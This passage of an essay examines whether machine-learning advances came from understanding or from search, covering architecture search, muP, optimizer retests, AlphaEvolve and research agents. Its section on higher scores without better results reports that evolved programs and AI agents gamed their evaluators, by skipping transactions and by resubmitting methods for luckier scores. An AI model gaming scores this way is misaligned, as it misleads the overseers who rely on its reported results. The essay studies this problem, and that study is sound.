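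Finally, looking only at cases where trials were counted probably overstates the role of search, because a calculation that rules out a whole line of work, as Carlson's did, leaves no trials to count.

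## Where improvements in machine learning have come from

Researchers should be able to find out what produced an improvement more easily in machine learning than in aeronautics or chemistry, because they can repeat an old experiment with one thing changed.

It makes sense to credit an improvement to understanding if it passes three tests:

1. Prediction: somebody said why the change would help before trying it, and later experiments didn't contradict the reason.
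2. Transfer: the change also helps in settings its inventors hadn't tried, such as a larger model, another task or somebody else's code.
3. Budget: the reasoning led to a better result than random search would have found with the same amount of computation.

An improvement can pass one test and fail another. A change may work everywhere even though its inventor was wrong about why, and a correct theory may be no more useful than sixty random draws. The budget test should also count the researchers' time, but hardly anyone measures it.

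### Random search over architectures

Neural architecture search at first required an enormous amount of computation. One early system used about 10,000 days of processor time to design a network for a small language task. Researchers then invented methods that needed less computation, many of them quite elaborate, but they rarely compared these methods fairly with random search. One paper compared its method with a single random architecture, and another used the best of eight.

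*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested two versions of random search with a proper computing budget. The simpler version draws architectures at random, trains all of them briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. It tried more than 300 architectures in two days on one graphics chip. The other version trains one large set of weights that all the candidates share, so it can score each candidate without training it separately. It scored 2,000 random architectures this way and then trained the best one from scratch.

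The language benchmark was Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. Networks are scored on it by perplexity, e^L, where L is the average error per word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 56 means the network is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 56 equally likely words.

| Method | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline, 8 architectures | 59.4 |
| ENAS, a leading search method, when others retrained its network | 58.6 |
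| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| DARTS, which searches by gradient, as published | 55.7 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| Best hand-designed network | 54.4 |

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, random search with early stopping misclassified 2.85% of the test pictures, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS had a lower error rate than both.

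These scores show that the elaborate methods, which their inventors had published as advances, hadn't passed the budget test. The scores don't show that random search is better than gradients, because changing the random seeds made a bigger difference than the choice between the two best methods. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their best language search with different seeds, the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5.

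They also don't show that knowledge was useless, because a budget test measures only what differs between the two searches, and both chose from the same set of possible cells. For the language task, people had decided that a cell should have eight nodes, each taking its input from one earlier node and applying one of four operations. That allows 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, cells. If a few hundred random draws include one that is nearly as good as the state of the art, good cells must be common in the set, and the people who defined it deserve some of the credit.

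### Changes to the Transformer

Most language models use the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that alternates attention with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. The original feed-forward layer multiplies the numbers that represent a word by one matrix, sets the negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tried layers with an extra matrix that acts as a gate. One of them, SwiGLU, computes

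(Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂

where x is the input, W, V and W₂ are matrices, Swish is a smooth curve that keeps large positive numbers and shrinks negative ones towards zero, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Three matrices have more weights than two, so he made each of them a third smaller to keep the comparison fair. The best versions lowered the error. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence".

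SwiGLU clearly fails the prediction test, but it has done well on transfer. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference. Gated layers such as SwiGLU were among the exceptions. At the time this was weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the changes that helped were either minor or came from that same codebase, and Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU, was a coauthor of the paper. SwiGLU has since become a standard part of language models, although changes to activation functions seem to save only a little computation.

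Narang's result is awkward for both sides of the argument. Papers that propose a new architecture usually give a reason for it, so their failures count against reasoned changes as well as blind ones. The result also shows that many changes published as successes don't really work, which adds to the problem of unseen failures.

Chance alone can produce successes like these. Suppose a researcher tries forty changes that have no effect, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the forty will look about 1.1 points better than the original network. (The half point is invented, but Li and Talwalkar's two runs differed by a full point.) Testing the change again in someone else's code removes most of this false gain, because the same luck is unlikely to recur.

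### Batch normalization

In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. For each signal x, the computer takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of examples and replaces x with

(x − μ)/σ

before applying two further adjustments that the network learns. They gave a reason in advance. As the early layers change, the later layers keep receiving inputs with a different distribution, and rescaling should reduce this "internal covariate shift". An image network with the method reached its old accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps, and researchers soon used it nearly everywhere.

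In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalization works by reducing the shift in each layer's inputs during training. After each rescaling, they added noise whose mean and size kept changing, which made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained about as well as one with batch normalization and no added noise, so reducing the shift can't be the main reason the method works. They proposed that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights move, so that larger steps are safe.

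The new explanation may need qualifying too. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, a gradient step of size η turns a distance w from the bottom into

(1 − ηs)w,

which grows with every step if s is more than 2/η. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a regularity that researchers found in 2021. When a typical network trains on all its examples at once, the sharpest curvature rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. If the step size largely determines how sharp the surface becomes, "this method makes the surface smoother" can't be the whole story.

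Batch normalization transferred but failed the prediction test. The reasoning behind it may still have been useful, even though the theory was wrong, because Ioffe and Szegedy might never have tried the method without it. Most language models now use a descendant called RMSNorm, which divides by the size of the signals without subtracting the mean.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts how a model's error falls as the model, its training data and the computation grow. A common form is

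L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no amount of either will remove, and the other letters are numbers that researchers fit to small training runs. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so a lab with a fixed budget can use the law to choose between a bigger model and more text.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020, and wrongly concluded that most extra computation should go into bigger models. With a hundred times the computation, their exponents imply a model about 29 times as large, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, which in this case means tenfold each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with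 70 billion weights, with as much computation as DeepMind's older Gopher, which had 280 billion, and Chinchilla did better. Later researchers found that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using small models, leaving some of the weights out of the count and choosing a training schedule that didn't suit small runs.

Scaling laws do unusually well on one half of the prediction test, because they forecast a number that can be checked by training the next large model, but they do badly on the other half because they give no reason for that number. Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the error follows a power law or what sets its exponent, and no theory can reliably predict the exponent from the data and the architecture. A scaling law is therefore the same kind of knowledge as Durand and Lesley's propeller charts, and is likewise safe to use only within the measured range.

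Comparing a scaling law with random search is hardly necessary for the largest models, because a lab that can pay for only one training run at that scale cannot search randomly.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A rule for copying settings from small models to large ones is probably the best example so far of understanding driving progress in machine learning. Researchers had always tuned small models and hoped the settings would suit bigger ones, but they often don't. In one simple image network, the best learning rate (the step size) fell by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer.

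Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain why with a tiny network. It multiplies its input x by n weights U₁ to Uₙ, multiplies the results by n more weights V₁ to Vₙ, and adds everything up. One gradient step changes each V by an amount proportional to the matching U, say θU. This changes the output by

θ(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)x.

If each square is about 1 on average, the sum is about n. Doubling the network's width therefore doubles the change in its output, and a step that suited the small network is too big for the large one. Dividing the step for V by n cancels the effect. But shrinking the step for every layer would be wrong, because some layers don't have this problem and would barely learn. The theory covers each kind of layer and gives a rule for how starting weights and step sizes should change with width. Under this rule, called the Maximal Update Parametrization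 or μP, the best settings stay nearly the same as the network gets wider.

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment very close to a budget test. They tuned three settings of a translation model with 40 million weights. The same amount of computation allowed either five random trials on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated the procedure 25 times for each option and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

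With μP, the settings from the small model gave a median score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. The difference was larger in unlucky cases, with scores of 35.27 and 33.62 at the 25th percentile. Training failed altogether when settings were copied from the small model without μP, so practising on a small model was not enough without the theory.

On a translation model with 211 million weights, the same amount of computation allowed only three direct trials. Direct tuning produced a working model in one of three repetitions, with a score of 25.69. Settings carried over from a small model worked all three times and scored between 25.94 and 26.42. The software's default settings, which someone had presumably tuned heavily, scored 26.40.

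Yang and colleagues still drew settings at random, but the theory let them run the trials on a small model, which took much less compute. Five random draws have a 23% chance of hitting the best 5% of settings, and 64 draws have a 96% chance, provided that good settings for the small model are also good for the large one. Knowledge usually directs a search by making each trial more likely to succeed, but here it reduced the compute per trial without changing the odds of success.

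They also tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights using a model 168 times smaller. The tuning took only 7% as much computation as the final training run, and the resulting model was about as good as a published one twice its size. This comparison is less clean than the translation ones because the model they retrained with the original settings mistakenly used an older form of attention, and their own model used higher-precision arithmetic.

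The theory still has gaps. Strictly, it describes only infinitely wide networks. Yang and colleagues called it a puzzle that the best settings for a narrow network can already be right for a wide one, even though the narrow network performs much worse, and in 2026 Simon and colleagues had only a partial explanation. The original list of settings that don't transfer also included weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Researchers check the rule again when they change the architecture. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes small runs to validate it for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word.

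### New optimizers and a well-tuned old one

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW has been the usual choice for language models for years, although many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten other optimizers with AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuning all eleven with equal care. For models with up to about half a billion weights, they cycled through the settings, adjusting one at a time, until no change improved the result. None of the ten was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

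Much of the claimed progress came from comparisons with weak baselines. Many papers ran AdamW with the settings from the GPT-3 paper. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast. Tuning that one number gained more speed than any of the ten new optimizers did over a well-tuned AdamW. Using identical settings for both optimizers is also unfair, because their best settings can differ. Lion, one of the new optimizers, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

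The retest also gives some support to understanding. The fastest optimizers all multiply the gradient by a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Muon, Soap and Kron do this in different ways, and each was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models. Since all three did well, the shared idea is probably the reason. Lion, which an automated search discovered, adjusts weights one by one. When every optimizer was properly tuned, Lion and the other methods of this kind were about as fast as AdamW. Lion is only one example, and it also saves memory, but it was slower than the matrix methods, which came from reasoning.

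Other retests disagree about the details. Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that AdEMAMix and MARS, which don't use such matrices, performed best on models with 720 million weights. Wen and colleagues think the results differ mostly because that study used smaller batches in its main experiments and tuned some learning rates less thoroughly.

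The results from 2026 are mixed too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again puts Muon about 10% ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, but reports 20–30% for a modified version whose lead grew with longer training. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) measured training time for small models on one chip. Muon led on pictures and AdamW on language, partly because the standard version of Muon spent over half the training time on its own calculations. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. Picking them at random from a fixed pool would, on average, lose 13.66% with Muon and 7.52% with AdamW on the paper's measure.

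Tuning also remains a problem. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a new way of setting Muon's weight decay that had seemed to be worth 1.52 times as much computation. Most of the gain disappeared once both versions were tuned, though a small advantage remained and grew with model size. Using settings predicted from smaller models reduced performance by about as much as this remaining advantage, so a lab that skipped the final tuning could easily have got the comparison wrong.

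### What a decomposition can attribute

Testing improvements one by one doesn't show how much each contributed to the total gain in efficiency. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that a developer in 2023 needed 22,000 times less computation than one in 2012 to train an equally good language model.

Nobody observes this number directly. Researchers look at how much better models became, subtract what extra computation should have given, and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual model as

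C = A × T

where C measures capability, T is the training computation and A is whatever is needed to make the equation hold. If capability rises a hundredfold and computation tenfold, A gets credit for a factor of ten. That includes better architectures, but also better text, more careful tuning and anything else that people didn't measure.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much individual improvements contributed. They built small models, removed or reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made a Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains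 would give 21.7. Because the gains overlap, there is no single correct way to divide the total gain among the improvements.

Two changes had effects that grew with the amount of computation. One was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the other was the correction of Kaplan's scaling advice. Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to the computation that leading models used in 2023 and got

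352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

for the Transformer, the scaling correction and everything else they counted. Because the factors multiply, they divide the credit by logarithms, and the first two get 88% of it. So one new architecture and one corrected rule seem to have mattered far more than years of small adjustments.

The extrapolation is very long, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model in 2023. A slightly different slope for the LSTMs would change the total a great deal. Hardly anyone has studied how to tune LSTMs at different sizes, so better tuning might close some of the gap, as it did for AdamW. The factor of 3.7 also depends on developers having followed Kaplan's advice. If they did, this part of the progress came from correcting a mistaken scaling law.

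Even a perfect decomposition of this kind would show which changes mattered but not how people found them. "Attention Is All You Need" argued in 2017 that the Transformer lets chips work on many words at once and shortens the path along which information travels between distant words. Working in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of calculations, so it wouldn't appear in Gundlach's totals. The shorter path might explain some of the gain. But the paper didn't forecast that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs would keep growing with computation, and that growth accounts for most of the 352. The Transformer therefore passes the prediction test only in part, though it passes the transfer test easily.

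Gains that grow with model size also create a problem for search. A lab that tests such changes on small models will see only small gains, and may discard a change that would have been excellent at full scale. Understanding why a method improves with size would be very valuable, because full-scale trials are too expensive to repeat.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach estimates that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but that its gain over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of two, with no yearly improvement.

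Better data is another source of improvement. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test its effect, because a model's errors on different collections of text aren't comparable. They took an estimate from earlier work that data contributed a factor of at most three, but left it out of their total as too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gain from replacing GPT-2's training recipe with that of OLMo 2, a 2025 model, to the gain from replacing web pages from 2019 with filtered collections from 2025. Taken at face value, their result means that better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, though they call that reading naive. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also attributes most of the progress to data, but adds that architectures and optimizers have recently begun to matter more. Epoch AI's *the least understood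 driver of ai progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer because so much of the progress comes from data, and that changing some assumptions could move the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

These studies seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Training on better text may improve a model's ability to answer questions much more than it lowers the model's error in predicting ordinary web pages.

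If data deserves most of the credit, the question becomes whether understanding or search improved the data. Some of the best recent datasets come from training a small program to predict which pages will make a model better, then keeping those pages. This is directed search, and the people doing it don't need to know what makes a page useful.

### Claims that a theory is on its way

Simon and colleagues agree with the search position about the past. They write that people discovered today's training methods "largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. But they expect a future "learning mechanics" to predict how networks train, much as physics predicts how objects move, and eventually to remove most of the need for tuning.

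Their evidence includes simple networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, scaling laws, μP and the limit on curvature at 2/η. They also point out that different designs often perform similarly. In image recognition, convolutional networks and Transformers reach similar accuracy when trained with the same computation, data and recipe, so some of the improvement people once credited to the architecture came from the training recipe.

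Most of this evidence bears on the prediction test, and some of it is impressive because experiments matched numbers the theory had predicted. Much less bears on the budget test. Apart from μP, the practical successes they list are scaling laws, which came from measurement; a way of tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data; and a few optimizers, including Muon and Soap, whose advantage Wen and colleagues found to be modest.

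Sceptics reply that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that successful networks are recent, so the interesting facts about them are too, and that sciences usually take several decades to develop. They also argue that a theory of one part can be useful before anybody understands the whole, and μP supports this argument.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI developers can optimize a system directly for the measure they use to judge it, which doctors can't do with patients. As long as the measure is good, performance rises whether or not anyone understands why, so the field can do without a theory for a long time.

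Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, so their optimism can at least be tested. The problems include how to predict scaling exponents and how to get rid of hand-tuned settings.

### Records of failed experiments

Shah's argument about unseen failures depends on what share of attempts fail, which is hard to learn from published papers. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers on architecture search from major conferences in 2018 and 2019. Five provided no code for finding or evaluating an architecture, and none provided the random seeds needed to repeat the search exactly. Ten reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search, so a reader couldn't tell how many attempts the method took to work.

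Better records exist for some kinds of failure. Wen and colleagues published the logs of their training runs along with their code, so anyone can see how badly an optimizer performs with the wrong settings. Narang's study records published ideas that failed in a new context.

Neither covers the ideas that a lab tried, dropped and never wrote about, which are the failures Shah had in mind. Companies presumably have records of many of them, because training software saves runs automatically, but outsiders can't count them. A run log also normally contains only settings and scores, not the reasons for the run, which readers would need to distinguish a reasoned attempt from a blind one.

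## What changes when AI systems run the search

Until recently, a person had to think of most changes to a program and write the code for them. Language models can now do both, so each trial takes far less human time. This makes knowledge that saves trials less valuable, and perhaps people could do without it. That depends on where the models' proposals come from and how well a computer can score the results.

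### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves a program by producing and testing many versions of it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate and returns its scores. The system then repeats these steps:

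1. Pick a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them in a prompt, with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. Ask a language model for a change to the first program.
4. Make the change and run the evaluator on the result.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

The database favors good programs but keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used millions of proposals, and each test could take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so each test can use about 100 hours of computation.

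AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven instead of eight, and using it at two levels handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. Programmers can apply such a method to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, and the saving grows with each level. Matrices with 1,024 rows have five levels, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90.

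Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. At Google, it made a piece of code used to train the Gemini language models 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Mathematicians can check the published constructions, but the figures for Gemini and the data centres are Google's own.

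The scheduling rule is short enough to read. For each machine that could take a job, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when c = m. A job that would use 20% of each resource gives a priority of −2.4, while one that would use 10% of the processor and 30% of the memory gives about −3.7. So the rule gives higher priority to machines on which neither resource will run out long before the other. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers can read and fix it.

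In ablations, results on the matrix task got worse when the researchers used only a small language model, left out the background information, or gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its earlier successes. The last two changes also worsened results on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. These results are averages of only three runs, but they suggest that the background information and earlier successes both helped.

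### Where the proposals come from

Older evolutionary programs changed code using handwritten rules, such as swapping two pieces at random. AlphaEvolve relies on what a language model has learned from code and text that people wrote. For the matrix result, it rewrote a program that looks for multiplication methods by gradient descent. It replaced the optimizer Adam with AdamW, added noise to the gradients, and added a penalty for values far from whole or half numbers, all techniques that a machine learning engineer would recognise.

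The final program took 15 successive changes. Suppose one in a million random edits improves such a program, compared with one in a hundred of the model's edits. Fifteen improvements would then take an average of 15 million random edits, or 1,500 edits from the model. These odds are invented, but AlphaEvolve does need thousands of proposals rather than millions. It needs so few because people had already worked out and written down which changes tend to help.

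People also contribute by setting up the problem. Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested many of the open problems given to AlphaEvolve and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Brooks's objection to Sutton applies here too, since much of the human ingenuity is now in the score and the model's training data.

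### Evolution compared with repeated sampling

If most of the progress comes from the language model's knowledge, the evolutionary search around it may add little. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by giving two much simpler methods the same budget as systems built for the purpose. Plain sampling asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

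| Tasks and budget | Purpose-built system | Plain sampling did as well or better | Sequential sampling did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematics problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimization problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

ShinkaEvolve is an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, and one of its creators helped with the runs, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased against it. But the comparison includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematics problem, and twenty dollars is a small budget for some of these problems. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 spheres and both simple methods reached 438. All three results are too low to be useful, since AlphaEvolve had already found 593, probably with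 a much larger budget.

Restating the problem helped more than changing the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three cheaper methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize. All three methods then reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as the first. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which matched its published result for packing circles in three out of three runs with the advice but only one out of three without it.

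Evolution does sometimes help. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that control mobile networks, in which each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary versions kept improving.

A likely reason is that some problems need several improvements in a row. Suppose a good program requires five changes, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. A program written in one go has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including all five. If the system can recognise and keep each correct change, it needs about 50 proposals. Arnold had the same advantage with her enzymes, but it disappears when a single attempt is often good enough.

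Most published comparisons can't establish whether evolutionary systems beat plain sampling. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another evolutionary system on six of nine problems at equal budgets. The ranking of such systems can also change with the number of runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three of them 40 times each, with 200 proposals per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between data centres, the system that ranked last on a single run ranked first when the comparison used each system's best result from 40 runs.

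### Agents with a score to improve

AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use other tools, carry out whole experiments. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small neural network. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. The company warns that this doesn't mean real training is 52 times faster, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

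Anthropic also had agents work on how to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. But the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

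A later study did better on transfer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it to a separate evaluator and shared the result with the others.

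For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

It then combined these shares by taking their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n shares), so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks gets 0.4, while one that closes 80%, 40% and 0% gets zero, although their ordinary averages are the same.

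For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't generalize.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The evidence also comes largely from Anthropic, reporting on its own model.

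Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from made no difference. The agents already had plenty of human understanding to draw on, so this result doesn't show that such understanding has become unnecessary. On flattery, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run.

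The agents also had to write down each method and its motivation before training, and couldn't edit the text afterwards. The resulting log has 1,601 entries, including the methods that failed, and is close to the kind researchers could use to test Shah's argument about unseen failures. An agent's stated reason for choosing a method, like a person's, may not be the real one.

### Agents without a score

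The same model did much worse when it had no number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each. The agents had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as they would for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

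The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents did have a sort of score, because other AI systems reviewed their drafts. An agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, over as many as fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A low score helps a search only if something can propose a better candidate, which here would have meant starting again with a different approach.

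Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, so the result may not hold for long. They also say that nobody knows how much progress at the leading labs depends on open questions like these, rather than on improving a known measure.

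### Higher scores without better results

Search works best when the score is quick to calculate and measures what people want. AlphaEvolve's matrix task meets both conditions, because a computer can check exactly whether a multiplication method is correct. Many scores miss part of what people want, and a system that tries thousands of candidates is good at finding ones that score well without doing what people want.

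Oved and colleagues came across a clear example. One of their tasks was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they all finish as soon as possible. The score was

1,000,000/(1 + finishing time).

The best program that scheduled all 100 transactions produced a schedule that took 227 units of time, and scored 4,386. Another program scored 21,277 by scheduling only one transaction. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared.

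Two of that system's 40 runs found this trick. One run picked at random would have had a 5% chance of including it, and ten would have had a 44% chance. More search therefore makes it more likely that the winner is a cheat. This cheat was easy to spot because its score was implausibly high. But a different system's best program left out about 45 transactions in one of three workloads and scored 4,973, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

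A score can also mislead because it is noisy. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier result. Gideoni and colleagues found that luck can also make scores misleading without any cheating. They compared automatically designed procedures for getting a language model to answer mathematics questions. The procedures that scored best on a small set of questions lost more than 10% accuracy on new ones, and did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

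People could repair the transaction score once they had noticed the gap, but in some research they might not notice the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if neither people nor agents can reliably judge some of the work, automated research can look convincing and still contain serious errors. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their agents' papers, but the experts who checked the papers had already spent months on the same questions, and most research doesn't get reviewers like that.

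### When a trial is a full training run

AI agents reduce the labor cost of an experiment, but not the cost of chips. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. Suppose an experiment takes four hours of work and $10 of chip time. Using an agent cuts its cost from $610 to $26. If the same work requires $1 million of chip time, the cost falls only from $1,000,600 to $1,000,016. By the trial-cost formula, knowledge that prevents a failed run of the more expensive experiment is worth almost exactly what it was before.

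So labs still have to search on small models, and the value of that search depends on how well small results predict large ones. Suppose that the gains from many possible changes follow a bell curve at both sizes, with correlation r between them. If a lab tests N changes on a small model and picks the best, the expected gain on the large model, in standard deviations, is

r × M(N),

where M(N) is how far the best of N random draws lies above the average. M is about 1.5 for ten draws and 3.2 for 1,000. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand trials give an expected gain of 0.97. With a correlation of 0.9, ten trials give 1.39. Matching that with the weaker test would take hundreds of thousands of trials. (The correlations are invented.) So knowing which small experiments predict large ones can be worth more than a huge number of extra trials, and μP is valuable for this reason.

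Some parts of a training run don't have this problem. When AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training code, it changed how the chips divided up a calculation but not the calculation itself, so Google could time the code separately and be fairly sure that the gain would carry over. But such gains are limited by the code's share of the training time. If making the code 1.23 times as fast saves 1% of the training time, the code took up only about 5% of the total, and speeding it up further could save at most that 5%.

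Architectures, data and safety training are harder to test separately. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works for days, because each test would take many long runs. They suggest training a model to forecast which experiments will succeed, and looking for quick measurements that predict the results of slow ones. Like a scaling law, such a forecaster might make accurate predictions without explaining them.

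Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental and depends mainly on how many experiments a lab can run and how fast. If so, computing power will limit progress once agents do the rest of the work, and choosing the right experiments will matter more. To test whether its models could make such choices, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had models suggest a next step. Another model, which was given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

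## Whether systems found by search contain understanding

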